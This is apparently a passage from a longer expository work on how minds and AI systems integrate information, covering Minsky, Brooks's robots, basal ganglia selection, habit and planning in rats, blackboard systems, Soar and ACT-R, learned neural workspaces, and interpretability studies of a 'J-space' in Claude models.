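Perhaps the parts of a mind can work together without a common medium or anything that combines their results. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described such a mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986), and people who build groups of AI agents have since taken up the idea. In Minsky's account, the mind consists of many simple processes, also called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child plays with blocks, an agent for building competes with one for knocking things down,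 and both belong to a larger agent for play. If their conflict goes on too long, it weakens play relative to rivals such as hunger, and the child wanders off to eat without any part of the mind having to judge whether eating is a better idea than building.

Minsky also suggested how agents might work together without a shared language. The word "apple" could send the same signal to many agents, each with its own learned response, so that one prepares for something red and another for something round. This kind of broadcast works only for signals the agents have already learned. Minsky was proposing how a mind could work, and offered little evidence that human minds do work this way.

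Rodney Brooks built robots on a similar principle in the 1980s. In his first design, the lowest layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors without a central plan, and a higher layer could briefly override a lower one. If a higher layer failed, the robot could still avoid obstacles.

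Herbert, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from desks. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers. The robot's own movements coordinated the wheel and arm controllers, which exchanged no messages. Split-brain patients may do something similar when one hemisphere picks up a cue from a movement the other caused. The method is robust and needs little computation, but a designer has to foresee each useful sequence of actions.

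Animals have a more flexible way to settle such conflicts, according to a theory that Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney put forward in 1999. They argued that the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain, select which action goes ahead. Cells at the output of the basal ganglia fire constantly and hold back the areas that produce movement, much like a brake. A strong request for an action silences the cells that restrain it. Another pathway strengthens the brake on all actions, so that weaker requests stay blocked. With invented numbers, a simple version would be:

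brake on an action = 5 + half the total of all requests − twice the request for that action

Suppose an animal's request for feeding has a strength of 8 and its request for grooming has a strength of 4. The brake on feeding is then −5, which means it is off, and the brake on grooming is 3, so the animal eats. If there is no food and grooming is the only request, the brake on grooming falls to −1 and the animal grooms.

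Lampreys, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, have much the same circuit, so it is probably older than most of the cortex's specialised areas. It is permanent and serves many parts of the brain, so it counts as a unifying architecture of the kind that settles conflicts, and it does this while sharing very little information. As in the competition to enter the global workspace, the outcome depends on the strength of each signal, but here the winning action goes ahead without its content becoming available elsewhere.

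### Habit, planning and uncertainty

Two systems can also compete when they value the same action differently. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by making them sick after eating them. The lever gave no food during the test that followed, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that they now disliked the pellets. Rats that had pressed the lever 100 times in training now pressed it less, but those that had pressed it 500 times carried on as though the pellets were still good.

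Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation in 2005. A planning system works out where an action leads and what that outcome is worth now:

planned value = chance of getting a pellet × present value of a pellet

A habit system keeps only a running estimate of how well the action has paid:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

The habit system doesn't record what the reward was. When pellets lose their value, the planning system's estimate of the value of pressing the lever falls at once, but the habit system's estimate stays the same until the rat presses the lever and finds it unrewarding. In the theory, each system estimates its own uncertainty, and the less uncertain one takes control.

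In this example with invented numbers, a press produces a pellet 90 per cent of the time, and a pellet is worth 10 before the sickness and 0 after it. Before the sickness, both systems value a press at 9. Doing nothing is worth 2. The habit system learns slowly, so its uncertainty is 40 divided by the square root of the number of presses. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but thinking ahead introduces errors each time, so its uncertainty stays at 2.5.

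| After the sickness | Rat with 100 presses | Rat with 500 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value of a press | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty of planning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Habit estimate for a press | 9 | 9 |
| Uncertainty of habit | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| System in control | Planning | Habit |
| What the rat does | Rests | Presses |

Control passes to habit after 256 presses, when the two uncertainties are equal. The well-trained rat eventually stops pressing because the lever gives nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press reduces the habit estimate by a tenth, so after 15 presses the estimate is below the value of resting.

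The theory also explains why reaching into the food tray stays sensitive to the food's value for longer than pressing the lever does. Reaching into the tray is only one step from getting the food, so planning has less room for error. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found in 2003 that damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex made rats act from habit even after little training, while damage to a neighbouring part kept them sensitive to the food's value even after a lot of training.

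Later experiments on people support parts of the account. Daw and colleagues (2011) had people choose between two pictures, each of which usually led to its own set of further choices but sometimes led to the other picture's set. If a person chose the first picture, landed by chance in the second picture's set and won money, a habit system would choose the first picture again. A planning system would switch to the second picture, because it usually leads to the set where the person won. People's choices showed some of each tendency, which suggests that both systems influence a choice rather than one taking full control. In 2014 Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty found prefrontal activity that tracked how reliable each system's predictions had recently been, as expected if the brain compares the two systems' reliability.

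Other results are harder to reconcile with the simple rule of 2005. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman reported in 2017 that people plan more when the stakes are higher. Multiplying every reward by five would also multiply both uncertainties by five, so a comparison of uncertainty alone should still select the same system. People must also be weighing the effort of planning against the possible gain. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that longer training had failed to create habits in people in all five of their experiments. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people who had better instructions for the picture task relied almost entirely on planning. Some apparent habits may therefore have come from misunderstanding the task, much as vague instructions seem to have caused some of the failures in the rectangular room. Uncertainty probably does affect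 which system controls behaviour, but the 2005 rule is incomplete, and the evidence that long training produces habits is much better for rats than for people.

### Choosing an answer and making a new one

The well-trained rat has learned that the lever produces pellets and that pellets make it sick. Its planning system combines these facts and gives pressing a value of zero. Competition with habit then determines only whether that value affects what the rat does. So even in this account, the integration takes place inside one of the competing systems.

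The rectangular room shows why choosing between answers isn't enough. Suppose one system uses only the room's shape and gives the correct corner and its twin a 50 per cent chance each. Another uses only colour and gives 50 per cent to each of the two corners beside the blue wall. Whichever system takes control, the person will find the keys half the time. But if the person's mind adds the chances from both systems, the correct corner gets 100 points and two of the others get 50 each, so the person can pick out the correct one.

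Adding up support in this way needs no language and little machinery, and it resembles Ratliff and Newcombe's proposal that people weigh shape and colour together. Both systems only have to express their results as support for the same set of options, in this case the four corners. However, this method can only select an option already in that set. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students didn't have converging rays among their options until they got the hint, so adding up support could not have led them to that solution.

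## AI systems built with an integrating component

A speaker might say almost anything, so a listener has no fixed set of options like the four corners of the rectangular room. A program that understands speech therefore has to build possible interpretations as well as choose between them. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program from Carnegie Mellon University that did this with a shared store called a *blackboard*.

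Hearsay-II consisted of independent programs, each with one job, such as recognising words or parsing phrases. They communicated only by writing hypotheses on the blackboard, each with a position in time and a credibility rating. A new hypothesis about a word could trigger the program that looked for phrases, which might add another hypothesis. A control mechanism picked the most promising next step. Unlike the workspace that Dehaene and Naccache describe in the brain, the blackboard held many rival interpretations at once. If the sound fitted both "tell" and "till", and both "rings" and "brings", the blackboard could hold "tell Bob rings" and the three other combinations while the programs looked for more evidence.

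With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, Hearsay-II interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences correctly. Harpy, another program from the same university, managed about 95 per cent without a blackboard. Its designers had combined what they knew about sounds, words and grammar into one large network in advance, and the program searched that network for the best path. So when a task is fixed, the designers can do much of the integration before the system runs. But they have to rebuild the network when the vocabulary or grammar changes, while a blackboard lets them add a new program without rewriting the others.

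### One decision at a time

A *cognitive architecture* is a program that supplies the parts of a mind that stay the same for every task, such as its memory stores and the connections between them. Two of the best known are Soar, which began in Allen Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon, and ACT-R, which John Anderson developed there mainly to model human behaviour. *Score* (2023) divides Soar's work into five phases, which repeat until Soar reaches its goal. *NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates them with a puzzle in which Soar has a tap, an empty 5-litre jug and an empty 3-litre jug, and needs exactly 1 litre in the small one.

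1. *Input.* Working memory receives facts about the situation, such as "small jug, contents, 0", and holds them alongside the goal.
2. *Elaboration.* Every rule whose conditions match working memory applies at once. The rules can suggest actions, here filling either jug, but can't carry them out.
3. *Decision.* Soar compares the suggestions, using any preferences that its rules have supplied, and picks one.
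4. *Application.* Soar carries out the chosen action, which changes working memory to "small jug, contents, 3".
5. *Output.* Any commands go to the parts that act on the world.

If no rule favours either jug, Soar reaches an *impasse*. It automatically sets up the smaller problem of choosing between them and works on that with the same cycle. It might simulate each choice and find that filling the small jug leads to the goal in four steps: fill the small jug, pour it into the large jug, refill the small jug, and top up the large jug from it. As *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) notes, Soar can also write new rules for itself, so it can avoid the same impasse in future.

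In ACT-R and Soar, many rules can match at once, but only one action goes ahead in each cycle. ACT-R picks the rule that best combines a good match with past usefulness. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, puts a cycle at about 50 milliseconds when the architecture models a person. Long-term memory also returns only one item at a time. ACT-R limits working memory to a fixed set of buffers that each hold one small structure, while Soar's working memory has no size limit.

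This bottleneck fits some of the evidence from people. When people respond to two signals in quick succession, there is a delay, which nearly disappears with practice. Michael Byrne and Anderson reported in 2001 that a model based on ACT-R reproduced both effects. In the model, a well-practised choice needs the bottleneck so briefly that the two tasks rarely need it at the same time.

Even with a shared working memory, some information remains inaccessible. Both architectures keep numbers that record, for instance, how recently and how often the system has used a memory. These numbers affect which memory the system retrieves, but no rule can read them. Laird describes a "wall" between them and the system's knowledge, though a system can estimate them from how long a retrieval takes.

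### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a general design based on what Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma have in common. In this *Common Model of Cognition*, working memory connects perception, movement, a memory for facts and experiences, and a memory for how to act. These modules run in parallel and share information almost entirely through working memory. Learning can change what the memories contain, but not the modules or their connections. The model has no extra modules for planning or language, which have to come from long sequences of simple cycles. This is nearly the opposite of Cosmides and Tooby's theory, in which the mind has many circuits for particular problems.

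Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom mainly argue that researchers with different aims had arrived at much the same design. Soar's developers mostly wanted capable artificial agents, while ACT-R's wanted accurate models of people. A shared model would also let researchers combine results from separate architectures. The agreement is less impressive because the designs have a common history. Newell influenced all of this work, and Rosenbloom helped to build Soar before he built Sigma.

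Brain imaging provides some further support for the Common Model. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including all three of the model's proponents, used scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task to estimate how brain regions influence each other. The model fitted the data much better than six alternatives, but those alternatives were simple hierarchies and hubs. The scans were also too slow to show whether the brain chooses one action every 50 milliseconds.

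### Workspaces that networks learn to use

In a blackboard system, people decide what each module does and what its messages mean. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that learn both through training. These networks contain many modules and a workspace with a few slots, each holding a list of numbers. At every step, the modules compete to write to the slots, and then all of them read the updated slots.

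The competition works through a calculation called *attention*. For each slot, every module gets a score for how well its current content matches what the slot is looking for, and the scores determine how much of the slot each module fills:

share of a module = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all modules

If three modules score 2, 1 and 0, their contents make up 67, 24 and 9 per cent of what goes into the slot. In a stricter version, only the few highest-scoring modules may write. The modules then read from the slots in a similar way, each taking most from the slots that match it best.

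A workspace with several slots saves fewer comparisons, relative to direct links between every pair of modules, than a workspace with one slot. The number of comparisons is about twice the number of modules times the number of slots, so 1,000 modules and eight slots need 16,000 comparisons instead of a million. With ten modules and eight slots, the workspace needs 160 comparisons instead of 100, because it reduces the number only when there are more than about twice as many modules as slots.

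The results were mostly positive but uneven. In one test, networks used the earlier movement of bouncing balls to predict where they would go. Goyal and colleagues measured how well each network represented the balls separately, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (modules communicate in pairs) | 0.28 | 0.083 |
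| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

A workspace with ten slots did much worse than one with five, which supports the idea that limited capacity is useful. But two slots did worse than no workspace, so the benefit depends on the workspace being the right size. When networks had to track an object that other objects sometimes covered, the best workspace version scored 71.3 per cent and an ordinary transformer 70.8, a difference about as large as the margins of error. Networks that learned one Atari game and then another did better on both with a workspace, typically by 11 to 13 per cent.

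In 2021, Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed a different use for a trained workspace: connecting networks that already handle different kinds of data, such as images and text. Each network has its own internal code, so they suggested training translators between each code and a shared space. Part of this training needs no matched examples of images and text, because a picture translated into the text network's code and back should come out as the same picture.

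Benjamin Devillers, Léopold Maytié and VanRullen later reported that such a system needed four to seven times fewer matched pairs of images and descriptions than one trained only on matched pairs. In 2024 Maytié and colleagues taught simulated agents a task using a list of facts about the scene, such as object positions. The agents could then do the task from images without further training. Agents could not do this if their shared space had been trained only to bring matching images and facts close together. In 2025 Hugo Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen had a network add numbers by repeatedly sending a digit through the workspace to a module that adds one. It did better than standard networks with more parameters on sums it hadn't seen. All these tasks were small, but the addition task comes closest to requiring the new combinations that a workspace is supposed to be useful for.

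### Workspaces for language-model agents

Developers have also built workspaces around already trained language models, using ordinary text as the shared store. In *MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025), a model writes notes after each turn of a conversation under three headings: the user's goals, reasoning and memory. A second step condenses the notes into a short summary, which it rewrites completely every turn, and the model uses the summary in its next reply. Hsing tested this on 337 conversations in which a user mentions something important, such as trauma from an avalanche, and several turns later asks for a recommendation that should take it into account. Seven models succeeded 84 per cent of the time on average with the system and 69 per cent without it.

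When Hsing tested the parts separately, the summary step averaged about 81 per cent across the seven models and the notes 75. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping an up-to-date summary, and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better with only the summary (87 per cent) than with the whole system (82). The baseline models did no extra work between turns, so some of the gain may come from more computation rather than from a workspace. Hsing also developed the system, and its notes are designed to record critical facts about the user, which is what the test measures.

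Other designs divide the work among several agents. In *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, Shang (2026) proposes a hub that broadcasts the current state to agents with different roles. One suggests ideas, another criticises them and a third chooses which idea to keep. Shang's reason for giving them different roles is that identical agents tend to fall into repetitive agreement. If recent ideas become too similar, the system makes the first agent's suggestions more random.

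### Who holds the football

Better performance with a workspace doesn't show how the system uses it. To find out, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. Each of its problems describes four people, four objects and four places. The holder module can read only who has each object, and the place module can read only where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" therefore requires information from both. Two other modules have no records.

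The model goes through four rounds to produce each word of an answer. In each round, the holder and place modules look something up in their own records, and all four modules write a message. The messages compete, and a weighted mixture goes to every module, where it can change what that module looks up next. The place module answers questions about the football. The workspace has no direct connection to the output, so a message can affect those answers only through the place module. He and Wu trained the model only on final answers and never specified what the messages should contain.

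Four models trained in this way correctly answered 98 per cent of new questions that needed both sets of records. When He and Wu switched the workspace off, accuracy on these questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points. On questions that needed only one set of records, it fell by at most 2.3 points.

### What a module can answer alone

He and Wu proved a limit on how well the model could do with the workspace off, when its whole answer can depend only on the question and the place module's own records. The place module starts each word with a blank internal state, so its first lookup can depend only on the question and any words already produced. What it finds depends only on that lookup and its records, so its state after the first round depends only on the question, those words and its records. The same reasoning applies to each later round and word.

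It follows that two problems that look the same to the place module must get the same answer, even if different people hold the football. If we group the questions that look the same to it, the best it can do is give the most common correct answer in each group:

highest possible accuracy = sum of the most common answer's count in each group ÷ number of questions

Suppose Jeff is in the room, Bill in the hospital, Cara in the kitchen and Dan in the garden. If each of them holds the football in 25 out of 100 problems, the place module can get at most 25 right. In He and Wu's tests, some answers were more likely than others, so the best possible guesser using the models' own records would have scored 46 to 53 per cent on average. The models scored only 21 to 27 per cent with the workspace off because they had come to rely on it so heavily.

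### A message from another problem

The fall in accuracy shows that something important passes through the workspace, but not what it is. The holder module might send Bill's name, which the place module then looks up in its own records, a process that He and Wu call *recombination*. If the holder module can see both sets of records, it might instead work out "hospital" itself and send that answer for the place module to pass on, which they call *relay*. Both networks would answer correctly, and both would fail if someone cut the connection.

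To tell them apart, He and Wu run the model on one problem and replace the holder module's message with the one it wrote for another:

| | Problem the model is answering | Problem the message comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the football | Jeff | Bill |
| Where Jeff is | Room | Not needed |
| Where Bill is | Hospital | Kitchen |
| Correct answer | Room | Kitchen |

If the place module does not use the transplanted message, the answer should still be "room". If the message contains the final answer and the place module passes it on, the answer should become "kitchen". If the message contains Bill's name and the place module looks him up in its own records, the answer should be "hospital", which is wrong for both problems.

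In the four main models, the transplant produced the recombined answer in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without it. The models relayed the other problem's answer in 1 per cent of cases and kept their original answer in 0.7 per cent. He and Wu also built four small networks, two that could only relay and two that could only recombine, and the test classified all four correctly in every case.

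The test works only if Bill is in different places in the two problems. In a more common version of this experiment, the problems differ only in who holds the football, so Bill is in the hospital in both. Relay and recombination then both predict "hospital", and the result can't distinguish them.

He and Wu then tested how the message has its effect. They kept the transplanted message but made the place module repeat its original lookup, for Jeff, and the original output returned in all but one of the 2,048 cases. When they instead kept the original message but gave the module the lookup that the transplant had caused, the transplant's output returned in all but one case. The message therefore acts by changing whose record the place module retrieves.

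One version of the model had three answering modules, for places, colours and access rights. Transplanting a single message made all three give their own recombined answers in 84 per cent of cases. This is closer to what a broadcast is supposed to do, because each module used the same message with different knowledge.

### Workspaces that relay or do nothing

He and Wu got a very different result by changing only the training data. They trained two models in which the holder module could read both sets of records. For one model, they scrambled the place module's relevant records during training, so only the holder module could work out the answers. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 new questions correctly, and both failed when the workspace was off. But after the transplant, the model trained on scrambled records relayed the other problem's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other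 model recombined in all 512. Scrambling the records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make four more models relay most or all of the time.

A workspace can also have almost no role. In another design, one module could read all the records, and the output could read the workspace directly. Two models of this kind answered every new question correctly. Switching off the broadcast to their modules, or replacing it with one from another problem, changed none of the 2,048 answers tested. The design allowed the models to integrate facts through the workspace, but during training the module that read the records had learned to combine them by itself, which was easier. An engineer who looked only at the design might have concluded that the system integrated its knowledge through the workspace, because it had specialised modules, competition and a broadcast.

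Switching a workspace off can also make it look less important than it is. He and Wu gave two models a second connection between the holder and place modules, and trained them with the workspace off half the time. With it off, the trained models gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512. But transplanting a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer, while random changes of the same size did so for only 3 and 2. The models did use the workspace, but they could rely on the second connection when it was off.

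A transplant in an artificial network can settle whether a system that carries two pieces of information combines them, a question that Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues' brain recordings left open.

### From a toy world to larger models

The main models have 6.9 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and their world contains eight facts in a fixed form. He and Wu also decided which module could read which records and which would answer each kind of question, so the models only had to learn what to send and how to use it. They faced nothing like the fortress and tumour problem, where the hard part is noticing that two pieces of knowledge are related. For every question about the football, the useful link is the name of whoever holds it.

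The results extend somewhat beyond the original set-up. Without further training, the four main models recombined in 95 per cent of cases in worlds with twice as many people, objects and places. Models with slots like those of Goyal and colleagues also recombined about as often as their general accuracy allowed. Competition between messages was not essential, because models that gave every message the same fixed weight recombined as well, although they spread the information over several messages. The experiments therefore support the idea that broadcasting can integrate knowledge, but give little support to the idea that modules must compete for the workspace.

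He and Wu also tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with no designed workspace. The model first named the owner of an object, then looked up that person's locker code in a table. Transplanting the internal activity for a different name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect was clear but much weaker than in the small models, and the researchers had designed the task so that they knew where the name would be. To test a language model on less artificial problems, they would first have to find out which activity carries the message and which parts of the model use it.

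## The workspace that training produced in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for signs of a workspace in large language models that nobody had designed to have one. A common test of conscious access in people is whether they can report something, so the researchers searched for patterns of internal activity that dispose a model to say a particular word, either next or later. These patterns also carried unspoken steps in the model's reasoning. The researchers named this part of the activity the *J-space*.

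Anthropic invited outside researchers, including Dehaene and Naccache, to respond, and published their three responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### Measuring what a model is disposed to say

A very slight change to the residual stream at one position in a text, in one of the middle layers, passes through the remaining layers and alters the model's scores for the next token, both at that position and at later ones. In one text, a change in a certain direction might raise the score for "spider" by three times the size of the change. In a second text it might raise the score by the size of the change, and in a third it might lower it by the same amount. Each result depends partly on what the text is about, so the average, a rise equal to the size of the change, is a better guide to whether that direction generally makes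 the model more likely to output "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues do this for every direction at once. Mathematicians call a table of such slopes a *Jacobian*. For each layer, the researchers average this table over a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and ∂ marks a very small change. The average covers all the texts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. To find out what the model is disposed to say at some point, they multiply the stream by this table and then by U, the model's own fixed table for turning final-layer activity into word scores:

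word scores = U × normalised [J(ℓ) × h(ℓ, t)]

This method, the *Jacobian lens*, produces a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and treats the middle layers as if they encoded information the same way as the last layer. The logit lens works well near the end of the model and less well in earlier layers.

The Jacobian lens gives one direction in the stream for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so different combinations of directions can produce the same activity, just as you can reach a point to the northeast by walking straight there or by walking east and then north. Gurnee and colleagues therefore approximate the activity with a combination of few directions, usually no more than 25, and only positive amounts of each. The J-space consists of all the activity that such combinations can produce. The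 units that carry it also carry the activity outside it.

### From spiders to ants

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it continued with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the activity lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts at every position, so 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would become 1 and 5. They left the rest of the activity unchanged, and the model's answer changed to "6".

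They then tried 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, and each time replaced that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The model's first choice became the answer that fit the replacement 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens can also show a word that the model plans to write later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line began. Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers.

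The spider result looks like what He and Wu call recombination, in which a later part of the system uses the message to look something up. But the direction for "ant" might already contain a little of "six", in which case the swap would have supplied the answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at an earlier depth, by about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models and wrote one of the invited responses, had a similar worry about questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital without identifying France as a separate step. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely.

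Using the same swap for several questions tests broadcast more directly. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. A direction that contained only one answer couldn't do that. They tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, and most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its concept of a number may not match the direction for the word. Overall, the results are evidence for broadcast, but they are inconsistent.

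### A small part with most of the effect

These swaps show that the J-space matters, but other activity might matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured each intermediate concept a second way, without the lens. To measure China, for example, they averaged the model's activity over many prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

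| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | Not applicable | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | About 10–15% | 61% |
| The remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | About 85–90% | 6% |

The fall from 28 to 6 per cent shows that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space.

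The model's reports of its own thoughts follow the same pattern. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model said "Soccer", but it said "Rugby" after researchers swapped in that concept. When they swapped only the J-space part of a concept in such tests, the new item reached the model's top five choices 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest of the concept did so 5 per cent of the time, and never when they held the J-space fixed. In another test, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity. If they added the direction for "lightning" while it processed the user's message, it later reported detecting lightning, but didn't say the word before then.

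Models can also put things into the J-space on request, though their control is imperfect. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in its J-space. A concept appeared less often when a model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the instructions didn't mention it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

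### What the model does without it

A workspace should matter for new combinations and much less for routine work. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with passages in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a question about each passage. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and for the currency before the euro it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still identify a French sentence that didn't belong. The pattern held across eight passages.

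"Spanish" was in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, so finding a concept there doesn't show that the model is using it. The passage was still in Spanish, and the model could evidently continue it from the text without using the swapped label.

Other information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. For example, a model has to track how many characters it has written in order to break lines of text at the right width. When Sonnet 4.5 simply continued a passage, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model had the information in every case, but could use it for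 an unfamiliar purpose only through the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache describe one of the experiments that their queries prompted. A passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country it implied or a different one. After "France" was removed from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to name another country. Avoiding the implied answer resembles the effortful control of habits that their theory assigns to the workspace in people.

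In the broadest test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, to avoid simply deleting the next word.

| Effect of the heaviest ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
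| Falls well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps contained information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

Gurnee and colleagues see a division between shallow tasks and flexible ones. But the tasks in the first row also require the model to choose or copy something, while those in the second require it to produce its own words. Since the J-space consists of directions linked to words, including words the model may say much later, removing them might hurt production as well as reasoning. Trivia questions don't fit the researchers' interpretation well, because many need only a single fact. Still, difficulty in producing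 words can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary text prediction also involves producing words and mostly survived. The Spanish and line-length experiments are better evidence, because each compares different uses of the same information.

### Where it lies and how much it holds

The J-space has little intelligible content in roughly the first third of a model's layers. It acts like a workspace from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model, and after that it mostly represents the word the model is about to produce. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

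Twenty-five directions is far more than the three or four items human working memory holds, but many of the directions are related. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present once it had read the first few, including some it hadn't reached yet. The model apparently represented the category through its members. Most of the animals disappeared after it read a single colour word.

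Entry into the workspace can be abrupt, as the theory of ignition predicts. When the model was given inputs that blended two country names in varying proportions, activity in early layers followed the blend smoothly, but from about layer 38 it settled near one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of evidence, and they still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated. The experiment also tested only a narrow form of competition, between two countries for the same position in a sentence. When the model had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell only moderately.

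The best structural evidence of broadcast comes from *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that copy information from one position in a text to others. A small group of them, about 1 per cent of the heads in the middle layers, copied J-space directions more strongly and faithfully than other directions. Disabling this group cut the rate at which the model reported a planted thought from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads didn't reduce it. Disabling the group changed the model's preferred next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

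### A set, a stream or a workspace

The J-space only approximates whatever the model uses. The lens can find only concepts whose names are a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two entries. It also lists concepts without showing how they are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the spider has the eight legs. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

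They also acknowledge two large differences between the J-space and the workspace proposed for the brain. They found no clearly encapsulated modules for the J-space to connect, and activity in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token, without looping back. Later layers can do some of what a loop would do, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. But the model can continue a thought that needs more steps than it has layers only through the text it writes, whereas the brain can keep a thought going without putting it into words.

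Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, distinguish three claims that people can confuse when they use the word "workspace".

| Claim | What it requires | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning | Strong support |
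| Privileged stream | These representations also share mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has | Suggestive signs |
| Workspace as the theory describes it | The stream also connects specialised modules and is broadcast to all of them | Modules and broadcast to them not shown |

Butlin and colleagues make a good case against inferring a stream too quickly from a set of representations. The lens selects directions because they have large average effects on what the model says, so it's less surprising that they also have large effects inside the model, and they might have them for unrelated reasons. One group of representations could serve arithmetic and another creative writing, with little contact between the two. The evidence from attention heads suggests shared machinery, but Butlin and colleagues note that the published scores are averages, so the heads might carry only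 fragments of the J-space.

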